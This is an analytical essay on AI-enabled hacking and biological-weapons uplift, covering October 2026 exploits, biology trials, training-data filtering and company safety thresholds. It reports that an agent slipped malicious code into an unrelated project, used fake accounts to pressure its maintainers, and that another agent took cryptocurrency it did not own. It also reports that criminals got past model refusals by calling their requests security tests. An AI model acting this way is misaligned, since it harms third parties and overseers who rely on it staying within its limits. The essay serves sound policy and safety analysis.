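In October Epoch AI published the controlled test of GLM-5.3 that Lee described (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). The test imitated an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources. The model was given up to 48 hours and only the information that was public when each Firefox version came out. It compromised all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours.

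The price of about $1,000 per version covers only the computing for a successful attack. Setting up a realistic test environment and running preliminary trials brought the total above $100,000, or more than $16,000 per version. A criminal could skip some of this work but not all. The cost per attack would fall with each additional version, so the method suits an organised group better than a lone amateur.

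Ament and colleagues spent about another $100,000 on similar attempts against Google's Chrome browser, but these failed. They don't take much comfort from this, because the attempts might have succeeded with better instructions or a stronger open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which may be such a model, came out days later.

GLM-5.3's six successes out of six can't be compared directly with Mythos Preview's 8 out of 18, because the two tests counted different things. Anthropic counted individual fixes, while Epoch AI counted whole versions of the browser, and a version can contain several fixes to work from. If a version has four fixes, and a model has Mythos Preview's 44 per cent success rate with each one independently, its chance of succeeding with at least one is 1 − 0.56^4, or about 90 per cent. A model no better than Mythos Preview could therefore easily have compromised all or nearly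 all of the six versions.

No safeguard at Z.ai or the other companies that supplied the model interrupted the experiment. The team had described the work as a security exercise, and a criminal might do the same.

The experiment also helped defenders. Epoch AI reported a previously unknown flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in the 27 October version of Firefox. That should make similar attacks harder. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but the model needed only two days. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. They don't say whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall.

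### What is known about October

The two flaws that alarmed people most in October were in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites. An attacker could use them to take over the computer that runs a site. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #84* that some security experts called the month "Black October" because of its run of incidents.

Two security teams independently discovered the PHP flaws with the help of closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, according to *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026). One team, from the company Calif, was working in an OpenAI programme to repair widely used software. A security audit had noticed one of the flaws in 2024, but PHP's maintainers had more urgent problems, and nobody could see how to turn it into a real attack. The flaw became urgent when AI showed that an attack was possible.

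The maintainers had planned to publish the fix on 22 October but moved it to the 21st as details leaked. The PHP Foundation blamed Calif for releasing a video of the attack, and the software company Chainguard for publishing repaired versions six hours early. Chainguard's head, Dan Lorenc, said his team had heard only that something was coming in PHP, and had found the flaw that same night by asking a leading model to look for serious ones.

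Attackers may have known about the flaws before the public did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *The Hackening*, relays Amazon's report of attacks as early as 17 October, four days before the fix. The US cyber defence agency, CISA, said around the time of the fix that it had seen no attacks. Five days later it added the flaws to its list of those being actively exploited and gave civilian agencies until 29 October to repair their systems, according to Lake (2026), in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*. In PHP's case, the listing is hard to reconcile with some sceptics' earlier claim that the danger was overblown because AI-written exploits often rely on unrealistic assumptions.

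Much of the visible disruption came from precautions. Several forums and hobby sites closed or stopped accepting posts until the fix arrived. The Internet Archive, which preserves old web pages, was attacked and went offline. Its staff used Claude to write patches for their older versions of PHP, and used models running on their own computers to simulate attacks on the patched systems. The site was back within about a day.

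The best-documented criminal operation of the month relied on older weaknesses. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes what the security company SOCRadar found in records the criminals left exposed on a server. The criminals were partners of two ransomware groups, which steal or lock up data and demand payment. The operation targeted an estimated 62 organisations.

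AI agents carried out the intrusions, while a person wrote the instructions for each victim and approved every step. The records contain 8,257 messages in 133 sessions. When a model refused, the operator reworded the request as an authorised security test, the same trick that worked for the hacker Uren described in Lawfare. Reused passwords helped the criminals more than any other weakness, and in one case a single password opened a victim's servers, backups and security systems. The criminals' notes record mixed results against the better security products. The agents let them attack more victims, but ordinary precautions could have prevented much of the damage.

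| Flaws | How people found them | Use in attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Two in PHP | Researchers with closed models; the 2024 audit had noticed one | Confirmed by CISA |
| Several in remote-access and web-hosting software | Role of AI not established | Exploited by the ransomware operation with AI agents |
| Those in the Firefox experiment | GLM-5.3, starting from published fixes | Epoch AI's controlled test |

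### Whether open-weight models were responsible

The case that open-weight models were to blame for the October burst rests mostly on timing and ability. The burst came about seven weeks after GLM-5.3 became available for anyone to download. The model is as good as Mythos 5 at finding known flaws, and Epoch AI showed that it can attack a real browser. An attacker who had heard a rumour about PHP could plausibly have used it to do what Chainguard did in a night.

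None of this identifies the tool that anyone used. CISA lists a flaw when somebody exploits it, whatever software they used. The attackers whom Amazon saw on 17 October might have found the flaws with an open-weight model or a closed one, or learned of them through a leak from someone who already knew. The ransomware operators got their models through OpenRouter, a hosted service that passes requests to many companies' models. The service could have noticed them and cut them off, so their case is better evidence of weak monitoring than of the danger of downloadable weights.

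The lack of a proven link between attacks and open-weight models is also only weak evidence that the models were not involved, because developers have no record of how people use a downloaded model. Investigators learned how the ransomware operation worked only because the criminals were careless with a server. Attacks by people who hide their work better are less likely to be connected with an open-weight model.

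Some of the October stories involve misbehaving AI agents rather than criminals. Lake includes a July incident in which an agent running on Mythos 5 could not solve one of AISI's security tests within the rules. It tried to slip malicious code into an unrelated public software project and used fake accounts to press the project's volunteer maintainers to accept it. They refused. Anthropic called this a serious alignment failure. An OpenAI research agent also took cryptocurrency from a wallet it did not own, though the coins were on a test network and worth very little. These incidents should not be counted as harms of wide access, since they happened in the hands of a government tester and a developer.

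### Lambert's forecast

In early October, before the PHP flaws became public, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April. He thought there would have been more break-ins as existing trends sped up, but no sudden jump in danger. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level of ability and that little seemed to have changed in the month since its release.

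He also said that the people most worried about open-weight models had in effect made a testable prediction that these models would cripple essential computer systems and cause a new kind of harm.

Some critics replied that nobody in the AI safety community had predicted a true disaster. Lambert checked and found that Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. Lambert thought Mowshowitz's prediction of chaos was more reasonable. He said the chaos had so far been limited to the people who run large digital products, but that this could change.

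By 30 October he still largely stood by the forecast but was "nervous about it", and noted that he was not a security expert. He thought "fine" might be the wrong word for a change that forces the whole industry to work differently at great expense, though he still expected people to muddle through. He noted that an exploit is only one step in an attack, since the attacker in the Firefox case must also get victims to visit a particular website. He also thought open models helped balance attackers and defenders.

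Lambert's forecast still has a weakness after his revision, because the release of GLM-5.3 in August was a much gentler test than a leak of Mythos in April would have been. By August, Glasswing's partners had spent twenty weeks looking for flaws. Anthropic had also moved on to Mythos 5, so the best-equipped defenders had a stronger model than anyone who downloaded GLM-5.3. After an April leak, attackers would have had the same model as the defenders on the same day, while those 10,000 flaws were still in place. Such a leak could therefore have been very damaging even though September was quiet, and the calm may be partly due to the restriction that Lambert thought unnecessary.

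A month was also a short time to wait, because criminals need time to build a new model into their methods and victims may take months to notice a theft. Lambert mentions late-October reports that hackers may have stolen billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but he rightly calls that industry a poor indicator because it has always had large thefts.

### How the predictions had fared by December

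Between November 11 and 17, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault led to the longest nationwide grounding of American flights in 25 years. Many people thought the disaster had arrived, but the Associated Press reported that the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them.

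AI may still have contributed indirectly to the National Security Agency's outage. The US director of national intelligence attributed the outage to work on repairing flaws. Organisations were hurrying to repair flaws that AI had found, and rushed repairs can break systems.

| Source of the prediction | What it predicted | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Similar abilities would soon spread, with possibly severe effects | They spread within five months; the effects were expensive, but no known attack had crippled essential services |
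| Wiblin, April | A disaster if criminals got Mythos | None so far, but defenders had the head start that an early leak would have denied them |
| Chmura, April | More attacks on known, unrepaired flaws | The ransomware operation fits; one case cannot establish an increase |
| Z.ai, August | Open models would equip smaller defenders | Hugging Face benefited from GLM-5.2; evidence about small teams is thin |
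| Lambert, October | More incidents, but no sudden jump in danger | Broadly right about events since August, untested for April |

On the day of the PHP fix, Joshua Achiam, formerly of OpenAI, compared the situation to 1 March 2020, just before the pandemic closed much of the world, and wondered whether "internet lockdowns" might follow in a couple of months. Mowshowitz describes people at a small conference that month expecting the internet to become severely hostile within six to twelve months. Neither had happened by early December, but the conference forecast runs until autumn 2027.

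In 2026, defenders did very well at finding flaws but less well at repairing them before attackers could exploit them. Besides Glasswing's discoveries, Z.ai says its models found 2,436 verified flaws in 269 major software projects. But attackers reached PHP sites before the repair did, and GLM-5.3 could attack Firefox faster than Mozilla could ship an update. The computer scientist Junfeng Yang told Lake that AI has made old flaws cheaper to find and exploit, while defence has not sped up.

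Yang thinks this advantage for attackers may be temporary, because AI could eventually install repairs by itself as soon as someone discovers a serious flaw. For an ordinary website, that would cut the slowest part of the process from months to hours. Operators of hospitals and air traffic networks would need to trust that a repair was safe before letting AI install it, and after the November outages they had good reason to keep testing first.

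## What the evidence from biology shows

Wide access to AI is hardest to justify in biology, because a contagious disease spreads by itself, so one successful attack could start a pandemic. Defences are also slow to arrive. Scientists designed a Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but the first fully tested vaccines did not reach the public until December, and by then the disease had killed more than a million people.

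The argument that AI could give people who already have a motive the ability to act on it is therefore most serious in biology, provided that AI does give them that ability. Researchers have looked for this effect in three ways.

| Evidence | What researchers do | What a strong result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test | Put hard written questions to a model | The model knows things that few people know |
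| Planning study | Ask people for written answers or plans, with and without a model | People can get this knowledge out of the model and use it on paper |
| Laboratory trial | Ask people to do harmless experiments, with and without a model | The model helps people to do the physical work |

Even a laboratory trial covers only part of an attack, because an attacker would also have to obtain materials and avoid being caught.

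### Knowledge tests

The best-known knowledge test is the Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025 by the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and its partners. According to SecureBio (2026), it has 322 questions, some with images, about practical laboratory work with viruses, especially about why an experiment has gone wrong. It leaves out openly hazardous material.

Each question has four to ten statements, and an answer is right only if it picks out all the true ones. Random guessing would get at most about one question in 16 right. The experts who took the test had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI and help from colleagues. They averaged about 22 per cent on questions chosen to suit their specialities. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored about 44 per cent and beat 94 per cent of the experts.

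A version of GPT-5.5 that SecureBio tested in April 2026 scored 52 per cent, more than any of the experts. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives about 54 per cent for a model from June. The newest assessment, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2 December 2026), found mixed changes in biology capability, with no distinct jump. Scores on this test have risen much more slowly than models' hacking ability.

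At 54 per cent, the model scores far above the experts' average but still gets nearly half the questions wrong. A beginner probably wouldn't notice a bad answer, though a virologist might. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the test as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish. That report used only the 107 image-free questions in a 279-question version, so its scores are not comparable with SecureBio's.

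### Planning studies

A model's knowledge helps attackers only if they can get at it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology various written and computer-based problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. People who could use several AI models as well as the internet were 4.16 times as accurate as people with the internet alone (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had also taken four of the tests without AI, and the novices with AI outscored them on three.

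The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with the models' help. The novices evidently asked the wrong questions or overruled good answers. The models' safeguards made little difference, since about 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be used for harm.

Only ten people answered the written questions, so the result is less reliable than the narrow interval suggests. All participants also knew whether they had access to AI, and a few found some of the questions online.

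Attack plans are closer to the real concern than test questions. In 2024 the research organisation RAND asked teams to plan biological attacks and found no significant difference between plans made with and without a model. Anthropic did find a significant difference when it tested Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Biologists with doctorates earned 64 per cent of the available marks with AI and 37 per cent without it, though the assessors considered none of the plans fully workable.

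### The Active Site trial

The largest laboratory trial so far had a much less dramatic result. The research group Active Site ran it between June and August 2025, and Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main methods. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

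Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They worked alone with a harmless virus on five tasks that together imitate producing a virus. Nobody told them which materials to choose or how to use the equipment. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was the share of people who completed three core tasks. The organisers had made assumptions about this share to decide how many people they needed. A separate group of experts and superforecasters had also predicted the share.

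| Share who succeeded | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks, organisers' assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core tasks, forecast | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Core tasks, result | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Growing cells, result | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The trial had only nine successes in all, too few to conclude much about the core tasks. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Even if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

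Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. It suggests that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and grew cells successfully about six days sooner. These results look like a modest benefit, and probably rule out a very large one for these people with these models.

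The trial was easier than a real project in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not need to obtain anything or join the tasks into one continuous process. But they could not study at home or ask anybody for help, and they had to stop after eight weeks.

### Why good answers did not become good experiments

Experts write the questions in a virology test, so the relevant details are already there and described in the right terms. A beginner whose cells are dying may not know which details to mention. In the trial, 40 per cent of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because it's easier to copy a technique after seeing someone do it. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than people who used it less.

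Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the trial participants' conversations and notebooks and found that the models had given a lot of bad advice. This is another possible explanation for the trial's result, which many readers took as confirmation that tacit laboratory skill is the main barrier. One core task began with a choice that participants could work out entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly because they had requested the right materials. But many had also requested wrong ones, and only 29 went on to use a combination and a method that could have worked.

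Twelve people completed that task, which is 21 per cent of the 56 but 41 per cent of the 29. The physical work may therefore have been less of a barrier than it first appeared. But the 29 may have been the most able participants, in which case better advice would not have helped the others as much.

The models have a related weakness in judgment. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records that real laboratories had at 20 decision points and asked what to do next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41 per cent of the marking criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although they often showed the necessary knowledge after a one-sentence hint. Novices usually lack the experience to give such a hint. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* adds that many tests use images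 selected for scientific papers, so they may leave out the ambiguous results that are common in everyday laboratory work.

This evidence suggests that people who already have some training will be the first to gain a lot from AI. SecureBio's experts found that GPT-5.6 Sol, with its safeguards off, meaningfully helped experts with work that could have harmful uses. The Active Site trial excluded people with such training, so it can't be used to test this.

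### What a newer model might change

One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), treats the result as specific to mid-2025. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and they handle badly worded questions better.

A small improvement in a model can have a large effect when a project has several steps. For example, a novice might have to complete three independent steps, with a 60, 15 and 60 per cent chance of success (these figures are invented).

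| Help available | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 60% | 15% | 60% | 5% |
| A model that helps with the easier steps | 75% | 15% | 75% | 8% |
| A model that also helps with the hard step | 75% | 50% | 75% | 28% |

A trial of Active Site's size would probably miss the difference between success rates of 5 and 8 per cent. The next model might help with only one more step, but that would more than triple the success rate. The null result from 2025 is good evidence that the models of the time did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but very little evidence of how close they were to doing so.

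No laboratory trial with 2026 models has yet settled whether they give larger uplift. In November, Rodriguez and colleagues still described this as something future studies could find. Even a clear result would need careful interpretation. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, they would expect the chance of a human-caused outbreak to double. They evidently think that lack of skill is only one of the things holding attackers back.

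Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, concluded from examples of models' answers that the models could already guide motivated people to develop biological weapons. The trial gives reason to doubt this for novices, because many participants had guidance and still failed. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue more cautiously that inexperience is a weak defence, since the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this some support, because more than half of the people without AI managed to grow cells, which the organisers had expected to be difficult without a teacher.

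Robots could reduce the need for manual laboratory skill. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 was better than the median expert at writing code for a laboratory robot. OpenAI and the start-up Red Queen Bio had GPT-5 improve a standard laboratory procedure over several rounds of real experiments. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, notes that OpenAI's latest tests include a simulated laboratory workflow that the model must carry out by itself. A simulation leaves out contaminated samples and jammed machines, so it is weaker evidence than a trial in a real laboratory.

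Automation also gives companies that run experiments for customers a chance to catch misuse. They can ask who their customers are and refuse suspicious work, much as DNA suppliers can. But people who own a lab robot can run experiments without this check.

Anyone can probably now download a model at least as helpful as what the trial's participants had, since the open-weight GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models in SaferAI's 2026 tests. If so, the modest benefit seen in the trial is already available to everyone.

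### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model

A developer who wants to publish a model's weights could try to keep the model from ever learning the most dangerous biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models from scratch on filtered text.

The filter worked in two stages. A simple program searched each document for words from a list of biological terms and let through those with fewer than two, which were nine in ten. A small AI model then read the rest and removed those it classified as being about the unwanted subjects. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training. A stricter version skipped the second stage and removed every document the program had flagged, about 8 or 9 per cent of the total.

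The researchers measured the effect with questions on harmless knowledge, as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. In the harder of two question formats, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge and common sense did not decline.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models on biological text. Earlier safeguards usually fail within a few hundred steps of this because they suppress the knowledge without removing it. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of retraining. Retraining on unrelated encyclopedia articles, which a harmless user might do, quickly undid one of the leading alternative safeguards but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

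The whole attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, and an attacker who could manage that could easily continue past 10,000 steps. Good training material may be harder to find. Other scientists had spent more than $200,000 producing the harmless dataset and questions that the researchers used, and dangerous material would require rarer expertise.

Filtering works much less well if the model can look things up. The filtered models answered well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer. Adding a second safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, largely prevented this. But none of the defences withstood an attack that combined retraining the model with giving it such passages.

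A model may add little when the task is to find a single fact, because a person who can find the right passage could simply read it. This argument is less persuasive for an agent that can find a hundred papers, compare them and explain them to a beginner.

The experiment also used small models, with 6.9 billion parameters. GLM-5.3 is nearly fifty times larger, and a filtered model of that size might work out some of the missing facts from related science that the filter left in. The only way to find out is to attack such a model, much as OpenAI retrained its open-weight model gpt-oss to look for the worst case.

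Developers also have to decide what to remove, since vaccine researchers need some of the same knowledge. SecureBio has since built BioTIER, a set of 542 test prompts, to help with this decision. It separates information that could contribute to a catastrophe from the much larger body of biology that ordinary research depends on. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a compromise for closed models, in which the developer keeps the sensitive knowledge in a separate database and gives the model access to it only for trusted users.

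### Why filtering is harder for hacking

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, and fails for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. Hacking doesn't fit the first description well. A developer could remove collections of known attacks, but finding a flaw is largely a matter of reading code carefully and working out what would happen if a user did something unexpected. Good programmers do this routinely, so a model that couldn't do it would also be poor at fixing software.

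A model can also learn hacking by practising, as GLM-5.3 did, and filtering its training data would not prevent that. In biology, a model can't practise on real organisms without a laboratory, and each attempt may take days.

### Patches and vaccines

The two fields also differ in how society responds once something has gone wrong.

| | Computer security | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| How harm spreads | Usually through further work by attackers, sometimes by itself | By itself, if the disease is contagious |
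| The repair | A patch, which costs almost nothing to copy | A vaccine, which people must test, manufacture and inject |
| Typical time to repair | Days for a browser, years for some power stations | Months at best |
| Pattern of harm | Frequent and mostly limited | Very rare and possibly enormous |
| Main evidence about AI | Real attacks and realistic tests | Written tests, harmless experiments and forecasts |

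People can learn from frequent small harms. Defenders learned from the attacks of October 2026 which repairs were too slow, while there was still time to speed them up. Years without a catastrophic biological attack reveal much less about the risk. Suppose the chance of such an attack is 2 per cent a year. The probability of five years without one would then be about 90 per cent (0.98^5). If AI doubled the annual risk to 4 per cent, that probability would still be about 82 per cent, so nobody could tell from five quiet years alone whether the risk had doubled.

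*Five Things (June 5, 2026)*, a science blog post, relays the argument that missing a biological danger does vastly more harm than a false alarm, so waiting for certainty is risky. This is the best reason to act on evidence that would be too weak in another field. If missing a danger is a thousand times worse, restricting a model is worthwhile once the chance that it is dangerous exceeds about one in a thousand.

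But no practical laboratory trial could show that the chance is smaller than that. Applied strictly, the argument would permanently keep almost every capable model from the public, including vaccine researchers. The harm from a false alarm is also hard to estimate, because nobody counts the cures it delays. The argument is more useful for choosing cheap precautions, such as filtering an open model's training data or screening DNA orders, than for deciding whether the public may use AI at all.

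### One rule for two fields

A single rule on access would not suit both software and biology. A delay based on how long software repairs take would be too short for biology, while a rule strict enough for the worst biological case would keep useful tools from thousands of people who repair software.

The developer of a closed model can set different rules for different subjects, for example by letting the public use it for programming but allowing only approved laboratories to use it for some virology. It can also fix weaknesses in the model's safeguards. When SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its outer filters off, the model rarely refused one set of dangerous requests, and OpenAI then supplied a version that refused them all. Safeguards still vary in quality. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 66 per cent of the high-risk prompts in BioTIER, whereas the best models refuse over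 90 per cent.

Published weights contain everything the model has learned, so whether the model is safe to release depends on the most dangerous subject it knows. Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data would make that subject less of a constraint. If testers retrained a copy of the model, gave it a search engine and found that it still offered a novice little help with biological weapons, the developer could time the open-weight release mainly by how long software repairs take.

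## How danger thresholds are set and tested

A developer who wants to release only models that offer little help with weapons must decide how much help is too much. Most leading developers do this with capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability at which they promise extra safeguards or limits on release. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to write their own. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies by December 2025, nine of them with capability thresholds. None of the twelve came from a Chinese company, although Chinese companies now make the strongest open-weight models. One of China's developers, Z.ai, had signed the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu.

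### Computing power, capability and risk

A threshold on computing power counts the calculations that go into training a model. A common rule of thumb is six calculations for each parameter and each token of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about

6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 10^25 calculations.

A developer knows roughly how much computing a model's training will use before it begins, and an inspector can check that amount against the chips and electricity used. But it is a poor guide to what the model can do, because developers need less computing every year to reach the same ability.

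A capability threshold describes what a model can do, or what a person can do with its help. Developers can test for this before release.

A risk threshold limits the expected harm. Aviation regulators, for example, expect any failure that would destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once per billion flight hours. Aircraft makers can estimate such a small probability because they have decades of records on how often each part fails. Nobody has comparable records of AI-assisted attacks, or knows how many people would attempt one.

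Most developers therefore use a model's capability as a stand-in for its risk. This leaves out who has the model, which heavily affects the risk.

### The companies' current wording

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, defines two levels of capability. A model with High capability makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and one with Critical capability could open an unprecedented route. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model. A Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version was coming, but OpenAI was still applying these levels in September.

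Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds "critical capability levels" and has added lower "tracked" levels for harm that would be significant but not severe. The table paraphrases the main thresholds of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, using METR's reproduction of OpenAI's biology wording.

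| Threshold | What the model can do | Relation to human ability |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology, High | Give people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Lifts novices |
| Anthropic, known weapons | Significantly help people with, for example, a science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Lifts novices |
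| Google DeepMind, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Help people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Lifts people with modest means |
| Anthropic, new weapons | Replace one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Matches top experts |
| Google DeepMind, AI research | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Matches expert teams |
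| Anthropic, AI research | Replace all of Anthropic's researchers at no more than five times the cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Matches expert teams or exceeds them |
| OpenAI, biology, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a biological threat from start to finish with no human involvement | Takes experts beyond their own ability, or replaces them |
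| OpenAI, hacking, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal | Exceeds nearly all experts |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) restates the hacking threshold. Anthropic's thresholds in the table do not cover hacking, although hacking was the reason it restricted Mythos Preview.

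The "novices" in these policies are not complete beginners. Microsoft's policy distinguishes a medium-skilled person with a scientific education from a low-skilled one. It rates a model High if it gives the medium-skilled person meaningful help with a known weapon, and Critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for the low-skilled person. OpenAI's "novice" is closer to Microsoft's medium-skilled person, so the undergraduates in the Active Site trial were roughly the right people for testing the novice thresholds.

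The companies also use different baselines to measure how much help a model gives. For its biology threshold, OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for its threshold on new weapons, compares it with the best models of 2023. A fixed baseline keeps a series of small increases in help from going unnoticed.

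Google DeepMind partly brings that problem back at a later stage. When it decides whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable, it considers whether other public models have the same ability and weaker safeguards. That makes sense for a single release, but it lets the least careful developer lower the standard for everyone.

Competition has also changed Anthropic's policy. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the company originally committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated the steps it plans to take regardless of its competitors from those it recommends for the whole industry but cannot promise to take alone. It argues that if careful developers paused, careless ones would set the pace, much as Dr. Amoral did in Scott Alexander's story.

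### An assessment step by step

When a model crosses a threshold, its developer must add safeguards and then decides whether they are good enough. The release usually still goes ahead. One example is OpenAI's 2026 assessment of GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability.

1. *Threat scenario.* OpenAI described the ability it feared, which was finding unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and building working exploits without human help.
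2. *Human baseline.* A score means little unless the assessors know what people can do. AISI's estimate that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete its simulated network attack is one such baseline. OpenAI's threshold itself sets no expert score to beat, but requires the model to work without a person.
3. *Tests.* Assessors give the model tasks that imitate parts of the attack. Astra scored 100 per cent on the exploit-building test ExploitBench, as OpenAI reported at its launch.
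4. *Full effort.* The model needs suitable tools, enough computing and several attempts, or a low score may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. Anthropic (2026) records that some of its own early tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or keeping the best of several answers.
5. *Judgement.* On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability. On 1 September, after more tests, it concluded in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the threshold, the first of its models to do so.
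6. *Safeguards.* OpenAI isolated its test environments, strengthened the protection of the weights and paused internal work that did not meet the new rules. It also set up automated monitors that read the model's written reasoning and can have risky activity stopped. Constantin reports that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing required.
7. *Release decision.* OpenAI first gave Astra to a limited set of organisations, then made it available to paying ChatGPT users and to businesses that build products on its models.

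In August OpenAI tightened its controls because it couldn't rule the danger out. This is sensible when tests are imperfect and the possible harm is large. But the results that prompted the new controls came from a model that already existed, so a rule that requires protection during development can take effect after the model has gained the ability. Google DeepMind tries to avoid this with "alert thresholds", lower levels meant to warn it that a model may cross a critical level before the next full assessment.

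A developer can also respond by limiting who gets the model. According to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Google announced on 30 September that it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for now. Google's framework treats a small private release as potentially much less risky than a large public one.

### Training gpt-oss to be dangerous

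Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so its testers need to know what it could do after a hostile expert has modified it.

OpenAI tried to find this out before it released gpt-oss, its open-weight model, in August 2025. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* calls the method malicious fine-tuning. The researchers further trained the model to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields:

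- In biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and rewarded the model for doing them well, while letting it browse the web.
- In hacking, they had it practise "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The model could write and run its own code.

The retrained versions of gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below High in both fields. Compared with existing open-weight models, they might have added slightly to what people could do in biology, but they did not substantially advance the state of the art. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

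This was a much better test than asking the original model dangerous questions and counting refusals. If the most dangerous version of gpt-oss is weaker than o3, and o3 is below High, then gpt-oss is also below High. This argument depends on OpenAI having judged o3 correctly. A model can be below High and still know more than most specialists, as o3's results on SecureBio's virology test showed, because the High threshold concerns what a novice can achieve with the model. The Active Site trial later gave some support for the view that models of that period did not help novices enough to matter.

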